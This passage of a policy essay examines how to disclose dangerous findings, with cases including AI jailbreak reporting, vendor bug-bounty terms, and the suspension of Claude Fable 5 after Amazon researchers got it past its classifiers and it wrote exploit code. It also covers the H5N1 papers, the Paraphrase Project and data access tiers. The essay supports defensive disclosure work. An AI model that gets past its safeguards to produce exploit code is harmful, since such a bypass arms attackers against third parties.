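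CERT/CC has spent decades telling many software companies at once about flaws in components they all use. A company can look up whether its product contains an affected component, but the only way to find out whether a jailbreak works on a model is to try it, because it may work on one model and fail on a similar one. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often tell one developer about a flaw and leave out the others whose systems share it.

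The harder problem is deciding when a flaw counts as fixed. A software bug is often a mistake in particular lines of code that a programmer can correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shapes a machine-learning model more than a programmer's logic does, so its flaws can be hard to locate precisely but easy to exploit. Retraining a classifier only makes one kind of attack fail more often, so the finder has no obvious moment to publish. The finder and the company could agree on a figure in advance, for example that the reported technique and close variants should fail 99 times in 100. That would settle when to close one report, but not what to do about a method like AISI's, which keeps producing new attacks.

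### When a fix takes years

Software also has some flaws that no vendor can patch in 90 days. Replacing an encryption method, for example, means changing every program and device that relies on it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to disclose about a problem of this kind.

Each company was trying out models it had not yet released when its researchers discovered, independently of the other's, that some of the cryptography used to secure online traffic was flawed. Both went to the US government before telling anyone else, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

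Three days earlier, three US agencies had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

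Secrecy was easier to justify here than it is for most software flaws. Publication would have helped attackers immediately, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI, even with early warning and plenty of money, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to replacement standards until the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations will probably need longer. Users also don't have to know what is broken to act, because the replacement standards already exist. According to the joint statement, these rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two algorithms in detail, on the grounds that neither attack affected any system in use.

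The secrecy still caused confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week in which people online, lacking details, made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks and much of the internet were days from being exposed. Anthropic had published unrelated work on post-quantum methods two days before the government's announcement, and many people confused it with the secret discovery, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had to explain that they were separate. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid.

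In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises how officials handled this. The US standards agency, NIST, put out one statement late on 3 December, without technical details or a link from its home page. Soghoian understands that independent cryptographers who knew more were sworn to secrecy. That left the public relying mainly on the NSA, which much of the field distrusts.

The companies could have avoided some of this confusion by confirming on the first day, as they did three days later, that the discoveries were theirs, that they were unrelated to the published papers and that the new standards were unaffected. Whether to name the algorithms is a harder question. Project Zero now names a product within a week of reporting a flaw in it, but attackers still have to search a large program to find the flaw. Revealing that a particular algorithm has a mathematical weakness would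 give away much more, especially to anyone with a strong AI model. But without the names, an operator with hundreds of old systems can't tell which to replace first.

The joint statement sets no date for publishing more, but secrecy probably won't last long. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, and they warn in the statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

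AI developers can learn something from this about how to announce a flaw they can't yet fix. But organisations can protect themselves from weak encryption by moving to a better standard, while a company whose safeguard classifier fails has no stronger standard to adopt in the time that secrecy gives it.

### What vendors accept, and why

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows counts of how those policies treated some of the problems they named.

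| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its replies | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in a text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and date from August 2025 or earlier, but the pattern is clear. Vendors accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security breaches or threaten their own property, but are much less willing to accept reports that their models say harmful things.

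Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. That is a sensible test for ordinary software, where a bug that lets people damage only their own account is rarely urgent. But it works poorly when a model's reply explains how to make a weapon, because the people at risk may never have used the service.

Google has also argued that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a company may be able to block a reported technique quickly without knowing how to stop the next one. A report is worth having even if it only helps the company block that technique.

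Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. For such problems, Longpre and Appel recommend that a report state how often the flaw appears when someone repeats the prompt. If a prompt triggers the flaw 60 times in 100, the company can check that figure and later see whether a fix has lowered it.

The burden of handling reports is a better objection. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI published guidance on programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed such programmes but warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work. They advised companies to get their basic security in order first, deal with known weaknesses, define clearly what counts as a success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open how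 to judge the severity of a bypass and how public a programme should be, the two matters that companies and researchers argue about most.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers may ignore reports to avoid legal liability. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid recording its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. The incentive is real, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a company ignoring a report for this reason, and outsiders couldn't tell this apart from a company having too few staff to respond.

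### Confidentiality without an end date

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that pay for reports of biological and chemical jailbreaks, impose the confidentiality terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, replies, findings and communications, and Anthropic's terms still apply after a jailbreak is fixed.

Anthropic takes a different position when it is the one reporting. Its policy for flaws in other people's software is to publish after 30 or 45 days, even if the maintainer never answers. One good reason to treat the two cases differently is that the details of a software flaw gradually become less useful to attackers once a patch is out, while a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. Help with a biological weapon could also do irreversible harm. These are reasons to keep the prompt and the model's replies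 secret for a long time, but they don't explain why a researcher should be unable to say that the flaw existed and how long the company took to fix it.

Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks shows that looser terms are workable. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and the terms explicitly allow them to tell other affected vendors. The channel pays nothing, but paid programmes have a purpose too, since Anthropic has argued that someone with no legitimate buyer for a jailbreak may sell it to criminals. A company could combine payment with an end date for confidentiality.

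Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a confidentiality agreement that would cover full prompts and harmful replies. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and there would be exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. The agreement would withhold nearly everything an attacker could use.

### One report for many companies

A researcher who wants to warn everyone affected still has to work out whom to contact. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), filling in forms for a dozen organisations can take a day or more, and many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

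FLARE-AI, the system they built, replaces those forms with one. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Other reporters fill in between six and about 30 fields, depending on their earlier answers. The system turns the report into a standard file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive it. The reporter decides whether to send it to them or just download it.

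CERT/CC is one possible recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a number in software security's existing public catalogue, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. A researcher in Barton-Cooper's position could send one report instead of approaching each company separately.

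FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it can't make a company respond. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by storing nothing unless the reporter chooses to send the report, but the organisations that receive reports must still store them.

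Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour a clearing house, an independent body that would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government agencies at the same time. The companies would then have a limited period to fix the flaw. Afterwards the body would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund the companies contribute to, and release figures on how long each developer took. Longpre and Appel had earlier proposed a similar centre that could set longer periods of secrecy for sensitive flaws.

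Such a body would solve the problem of coordinating disclosure across many vendors and could pressure the slow ones. It could do little about downloaded models beyond warning whoever makes the next version. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need better security than most of its members.

The US government began setting up a clearing house of its own under an executive order of 2 June 2026. A government body can bring in intelligence agencies and insist on answers, but companies have to trust that a report will lead to a repair rather than a ban. Ten days after the order, a report about Anthropic's newest model led to a near-ban.

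### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong classifiers to block help with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to vetted organisations that use it for defence. According to Anthropic, government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

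Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June applied export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it suspended both models for everyone.

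The argument that followed was about how much the bypass mattered. The government had some grounds for alarm, because a safeguard had failed within three days and the model behind it was the one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without restrictions. Officials could not immediately tell whether Amazon had found a small gap or part of a large one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that Amazon's chief executive had called about the findings.

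Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had done nothing special. In its tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company classed the behaviour as routine defensive work that its classifiers normally blocked only as a precaution. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and Amazon's prompts had got requests of this kind past them.

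Anthropic chose those tests and had a lot to lose, but others who knew the details agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and described the prompts as support for defensive work. She may not have been fully independent, because she fits Axios's description of an unnamed bug hunter whom Anthropic had brought in to assess the findings.

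Moussouris warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and Anthropic's fix did. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless requests during everyday programming. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

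Based on the evidence that has come out, the suspension was an overreaction to this particular bypass. In coordinated disclosure, someone checks what a flaw lets an attacker do before anyone decides on a remedy. The overreaction happened because that order was reversed. The comparison with other models, which showed how little the bypass added, came after the suspension was in force. The episode also gave companies a reason to fear reports and researchers a reason to wonder what their reports might lead to.

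### Measuring severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

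| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
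| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak level 0 and stops there. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic allows assessors to raise but not lower. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, which would apply to AISI's attack, or because the jailbreak has already exposed a serious flaw in widely used software.

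Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in a small component that a vast number of programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of other people's computers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given an attacker a way into undefended systems around the world. A jailbreak that got the same answer from a present-day model would score 0 overall, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

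This criterion scores added risk, and it would have shortened the argument over Fable 5. If a much weaker model can write the same demonstration, the bypass adds almost no capability, even if it is embarrassing. Anthropic proposed the scale straight after a dispute in which the criterion favoured its side, which is a reason for others to do the scoring. But the criterion is sound, and it can also count against a company whose model is ahead of the rest.

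On this scale, publishing a software flaw lowers the score of any jailbreak that finds it, because scanners and defenders catch up. Publishing the jailbreak itself raises the score, because discoverability goes from the bottom of its range to the top. A research team can therefore use the fourth criterion to estimate how much secrecy would help. Secrecy keeps the score down for a technique that took months of specialist work, but hardly changes it for one that any hobbyist could stumble on, because that score is already high.

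Applying the scale takes judgement, since capability gain depends on which other models and tools the assessor tries, and the comparison goes out of date whenever someone releases a stronger model. Regular retesting could help a company decide when confidentiality should end. A jailbreak that gives attackers a capability they can't get elsewhere in June may give them nothing new by December, so the company could retest old reports every few months and release those whose capability gain had fallen to zero. The method would work less well outside computer security, because assessors can run a scanner to see whether it finds a vulnerability, but they can't safely test whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen are better than those already in print.

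## How biology handles dangerous results

If a paper explains how to make a virus more dangerous, no vendor can patch the virus, and developing a vaccine takes far longer than the 90 days that software companies usually get to fix a flaw. Biologists have therefore tried to control dangerous results by reviewing them before publication and giving the details only to people who need them. Their best-known attempt, over two bird flu papers in 2011, failed because nobody could set up a way to share the details with only those people. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft did set up a way to do this, but for a flaw that vendors could fix.

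### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In the papers, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported making versions that could spread between mammals. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which genetic changes surveillance laboratories should watch for, but the same details might help someone make a pandemic virus on purpose.

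The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, for advice. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the first eight reviewers received the manuscripts by courier in October, with orders to destroy them afterwards. The rest of the board's 22 voting members soon joined, and they deliberated for five and a half weeks. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NSABB (2012) later described the goal as warning the world about H5N1's pandemic potential while giving as little help as possible to anyone with bad intentions.

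The advice wasn't binding, and it came after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September and dozens of people had read the manuscripts. Both journals still held the papers back. The editors of *Science* said their final decision would depend on how the government planned to get the withheld details to the scientists who needed them. In a statement reproduced by the National Academies, the government said it was working on a secure way to do this.

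A system for sharing the details with selected researchers was never produced. The people with the strongest case for seeing them worked on flu surveillance in many countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating, so someone would have had to vet applicants all over the world. US federal policy since 1985 had also allowed only two options for sensitive basic research, which were to classify it or leave it unrestricted. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and other experts, who concluded that nobody could build a sharing system quickly enough for these two papers. In July, after both had appeared in full, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) still listed limited access to results among the issues for Congress to consider.

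The board had changed its mind by then. In late March it reviewed revised manuscripts, heard the latest security information and voted to publish both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the details could improve surveillance. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. The Dutch government also treated Fouchier's paper as an export that needed a licence. He first said he would publish without one, then applied for one and got it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

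The reversal is weak evidence that the details were harmless, because the board's first choice, publishing in part and sharing the rest privately, was no longer possible. Its members had to choose between giving the details to everyone and keeping them from the laboratories that tracked the virus. No known attack has used the papers, but very few groups could have used them, so this is only mildly reassuring. A more useful lesson is that a way to share details privately has to exist before a dangerous result arrives. Journals held these papers for months, but they were very unlikely to wait years for someone to design such a system.

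### US rules since 2012

Flu researchers had paused this type of experiment in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Collins and Fauci, who then led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its infectious disease institute, praised the pause for giving everyone time to think. Researchers with US funding agreed to wait longer, until the government had a framework for deciding which experiments to support. The rules that followed dealt mostly with what the government would fund.

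| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must review the projects they fund on 15 dangerous agents and toxins |
| September 2014 | Universities and other institutions must review such projects too |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| 2017 | A health department panel starts reviewing proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens, and the pause ends |
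| May 2024 | A single policy combines and widens the earlier ones, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | An executive order suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and demands a new policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy replaces all the earlier ones |

"Gain-of-function" research changes an organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one, and the dispute is about changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. Critics thought the early rules did little to stop such work. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) points out that the 2017 panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Outsiders could not tell whether this was because few projects were dangerous enough to need review, since the funding agencies decided which ones to refer.

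The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed the executive order the day before. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the policy, say the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. The order set a 120-day deadline for a replacement, but the replacement took more than 14 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the earlier policies had not covered.

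The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might fall under the ban, the researcher and a committee at the institution must assess it, and a single independent body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared no such risk. An institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Researchers must keep reassessing their work, and if they find it is prohibited, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This duty addresses a weakness exposed by the bird flu dispute, in which the board saw the results only after the teams had written them up.

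Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 funding suspension stays in force until the guidance and review bodies are in place. The policy does not cover private research, although an interagency group is to look into covering it.

Scientists disagree about whether the new rules are an improvement. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the prohibited categories are so broad that they will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The earlier policies relied partly on lists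 of organisms, while the new one depends on whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This standard can cover risks nobody thought to list, but two committees acting in good faith can interpret it quite differently.

The policy covers publication in much less detail. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for risky papers, and if a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and whether their institution reviewed the work. A project's safety plan can include warning a journal before submission. According to an official summary by ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness office, the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Authors and editors are therefore still mainly responsible for deciding what to do with a dangerous finished paper, the question that divided the board in 2012.

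Work done entirely on computers is also mostly exempt, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign organisation or person on a list of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. A project like the one Microsoft began in 2023 would therefore not need this review today. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology rather than restrict them.

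### The Paraphrase Project

Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies, whose software checks each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools that design proteins could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it, without losing its harmful function.

He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea on computers while preparing a case study for a workshop that October. Nearly all of the redesigned sequences passed the checks. Jacob Beal, whose team makes screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, later ran 10,000 versions of one toxin through his program, which caught almost none. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up the paper and advised Horvitz not to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing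 the next bioweapon*. The 2011 board had needed weeks of formal review to do what this private conversation did before any journal was involved.

The team then followed coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff about how to handle an unfixed flaw. A small group that included DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations worked on the problem confidentially for ten months. The Microsoft researchers played the attacker, producing new test sequences that the software makers tried to detect. The group distributed the resulting fixes to DNA companies around the world and waited until they were widely used before telling the public.

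Deciding whom to tell along the way was difficult. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group's rule of thumb was that it could tell anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because keeping the result secret from such a person would gain nothing. This is a sensible test of added risk for a confidential conversation, but it would be dangerous for publication, since a paper also reaches everyone who lacks the skill.

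Once the fixes were in place, the team spent weeks discussing publication with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted to publish everything so that the work could be reproduced and extended, while others wanted to withhold as much as possible. The team's first submission to *Science* leaned towards caution, and the journal rejected it because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz told The Tech he wasn't surprised, because the team had partly aimed to stop the wrong people from reproducing it.

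The team decided to publish the main results openly and give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that shares them only with approved researchers. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025, two years after the first tests.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *The Paraphrase Project* that the fixes greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals, with the updated programs catching about 97% of them on average. The full test used more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, but the results rest on computer predictions. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic, including those that still escape detection. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist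 at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them.

The remaining gap is a concern mainly if someone is looking for it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company that took part in the project, told the same reporters that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. His figure is less reassuring about skilled criminals than about ordinary ones, because a company can refer only the orders that its software or staff notice, and the project began with the discovery that the software missed nearly all of one kind of order.

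The fixes also cover only orders placed with companies that use them. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules that will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will verify the screening software and regularly attack it to look for weaknesses. That would make the Paraphrase Project's one-off exercise routine. The rules take full effect in October 2027 and don't cover private buyers, though a supplier that serves both groups may well screen everyone. In June, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who urged lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

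### Who may see the withheld material

A researcher who wants the restricted files applies to IBBIS, giving their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to the material they will receive and includes a promise of confidentiality. The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself.

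Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and staff indefinitely. Horvitz does not give the sum in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. He modelled the arrangement on a Stanford study of AI that has funding for as long as the university exists. The arrangement also includes rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for handing the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Without such provisions, an offer to share data "on request" may be worthless after a few years because researchers change jobs and projects end, a problem that authors usually ignore.

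The 2012 plan and this one had similar designs, but Microsoft had several advantages. Its team had two years to prepare and faced no outbreak. The companies that most urgently needed the details were already part of the project, so IBBIS only had to serve people who came later. In 2012, flu laboratories around the world were waiting for the withheld methods. As a private non-profit, IBBIS could also write its own contracts without first settling how several governments' laws applied.

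The system could still fail in several ways. A committee can check an applicant's identity and employer much more easily than their intentions. If an approved researcher leaks the code, IBBIS can complain under the confidentiality agreement but can't get the code back. The committee may also treat affiliation as a convenient sign of legitimacy and turn away capable people who work independently or at institutions its members don't know. If applications take too long, researchers may rebuild the software themselves and share it without restrictions. The protein design tools that Microsoft used are open source, and Beal's rule of thumb assumed that some people could repeat the work in hours. The tiers therefore slow down people with moderate skill the most, and the protection will weaken as the tools get easier to use.

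A subtler failure would be keeping the material secret after the danger had passed. People blame a steward for releasing something that causes harm, but hardly anyone notices research that never happened because the data were unavailable. The release rules would work better with fixed review dates, so that keeping a file secret past each date required a new decision.

Publishing less was also an option. A few years earlier, another team had used AI to generate 40,000 molecules that met its criteria for resembling nerve agents, then published a warning but withheld the chemical structures. The warning was enough to alert the field, but nobody else could use the structures to build a filter or check the predictions. Tiered access takes more work and is worth it mainly when defenders have a use for the details, as the makers of screening software did.

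### Access levels for biological data

IBBIS controls the files from one project. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, February 2026) proposes similar controls for a category of data. Governments and funders would restrict a narrow set of data on pathogens that could give AI models dangerous abilities. The five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, are named after the biosafety levels that laboratories already use for handling organisms. Each level adds controls to those of the level below. Nearly all biological data would stay open, and the strictest rules would apply to new data that link a virus's genes to how it spreads, causes disease or escapes immunity.

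The proposal depends on the idea that a model can't easily learn what its training data leave out. There is some evidence for this. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, notes that two leading biological AI models did much worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers withheld certain viral data from training. But those tests don't show how well a model would do if someone later trained it on the missing data, and much viral data is already public. Presumably the proposal concentrates on new data because nobody has copied it yet.

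Medical researchers already work this way with patients' records. The proposal cites a large US health study and a British system, OpenSAFELY, that give vetted scientists controlled access to private data. These examples show that scientists will put up with applications and restricted computers if they want the data enough. The hardest case is a new outbreak, when laboratories need to share results on a dangerous virus quickly and widely, even though those results may belong at the highest level. Flu scientists made much the same objection in 2012.

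The commentary also covers a January 2026 report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The report sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and matches each level to a check on users, ranging from no check to documents about the particular project and oversight by an institution. It favours offering risky tools through an online service rather than as downloads, because the developer can then watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place.

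The academic's doubts are about motives and money. Universities took years to start counting open-source software towards promotion, and most committees would not give the same credit for a tool that only approved users can use. Running a service also costs money every year, while uploading the model once costs almost nothing. Unlike a doctoral student with the same result, Horvitz could get around both problems, because his career did not depend on a promotion committee and Microsoft could pay for an endowment.

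### Checkpoints that AI safety research lacks

A government official, several competing companies, a panel of outside experts, a journal's editors and a standing access committee all saw the Paraphrase Project before the public read about it. By contrast, only the research team weighed the risks of the refusal direction before posting it, and Barton-Cooper tested his generator out of curiosity. Nanda and Barton-Cooper were careful by the standards of their field, but the field had no routine step at which an outsider would have looked at their work.

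*Science* could delay the bird flu paper and send back the Paraphrase manuscript because the public had not yet seen either one. AI conferences mostly lack this power because researchers have often put their paper and code online before reviewers open them, so rejection can't withdraw anything. Reviewers' demands also differ. ICML accepted AISI's jailbreaking paper without its code or attack strings, which was convenient for security but left outsiders with no established way to obtain them. *Science* refused to accept a vague description, which led Horvitz to create a way for outsiders to obtain the withheld details.

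AI safety research could fairly easily copy biology's use of funders as a checkpoint, since a grant can require a review before publication just as the US government requires one before an experiment. Such a review would catch only some dangerous results. Arditi and colleagues set out to explain how a model refuses requests, and no committee reading that plan would have predicted a five-dollar jailbreak. Biology also produces results that reviewers don't foresee, so the 2026 policy makes researchers reassess the risks as they work. Delay is another problem, because a 90-day review is tolerable for a laboratory project that takes years but could last as long as some entire AI safety projects.

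The number of people to warn matters more than any of these procedures. According to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, only a few companies make most complex synthetic DNA. An attacker with a redesigned sequence will probably have to get past one of them. There are also few enough companies hosting AI models for a researcher to warn them privately.

Downloaded models have no such check. Their closest parallel in biology is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The new US rules require these machines to block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised. An equivalent safeguard on an open-weight model would have to keep working even though the owner can change any of the model's weights.

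Someone who learns how to redesign a toxin still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill, each of which gives defenders another chance to stop them, while someone with a working jailbreak needs only a computer. AI attack code is therefore more immediately useful to an attacker than most biology papers. It is also easier to rebuild, because anyone can test a guess in seconds and try again, so withholding it probably delays attackers less than withholding a laboratory method would.

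The worst outcome is also usually less severe in AI safety work. An abliterated model that writes scam messages does limited damage, while a pandemic virus could kill millions, which is why biology's reviews are so demanding. The exception is AI research that could give real help with biological weapons, such as a universal jailbreak for the classifiers that block such help. This research could do as much harm as dangerous biology research, but it seldom gets the same scrutiny.

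AI researchers have begun to improvise parts of the system. Barton-Cooper and the scheming-monitor team share some of what they withheld with selected applicants, but the people who did the research also judge the applicants, keep the files and answer the emails. They have no endowment, nobody lined up to take over, and no outside expert to tell them when they misjudge an applicant, though they may know the material better than any committee would.

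## Weighing full publication, delay, prior testing and withheld code

An AI safety team whose work could help attackers must decide what to release, usually without the review boards and access committees that biologists have. It can publish everything, release the work in stages, or have skilled attackers test it first. It can also publish the findings but withhold the code or trained parts, share them only with vetted people, or say nothing. Teams often combine these options. AISI, for example, warned two companies, waited at least six weeks, then published a paper without the code.

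### What each option costs

Full publication most helps defenders whom nobody would think to warn, such as small developers and students, but attackers may harm people before a defence exists. Publishing in full works badly when no fix can reach the vulnerable systems, and a team can't undo it.

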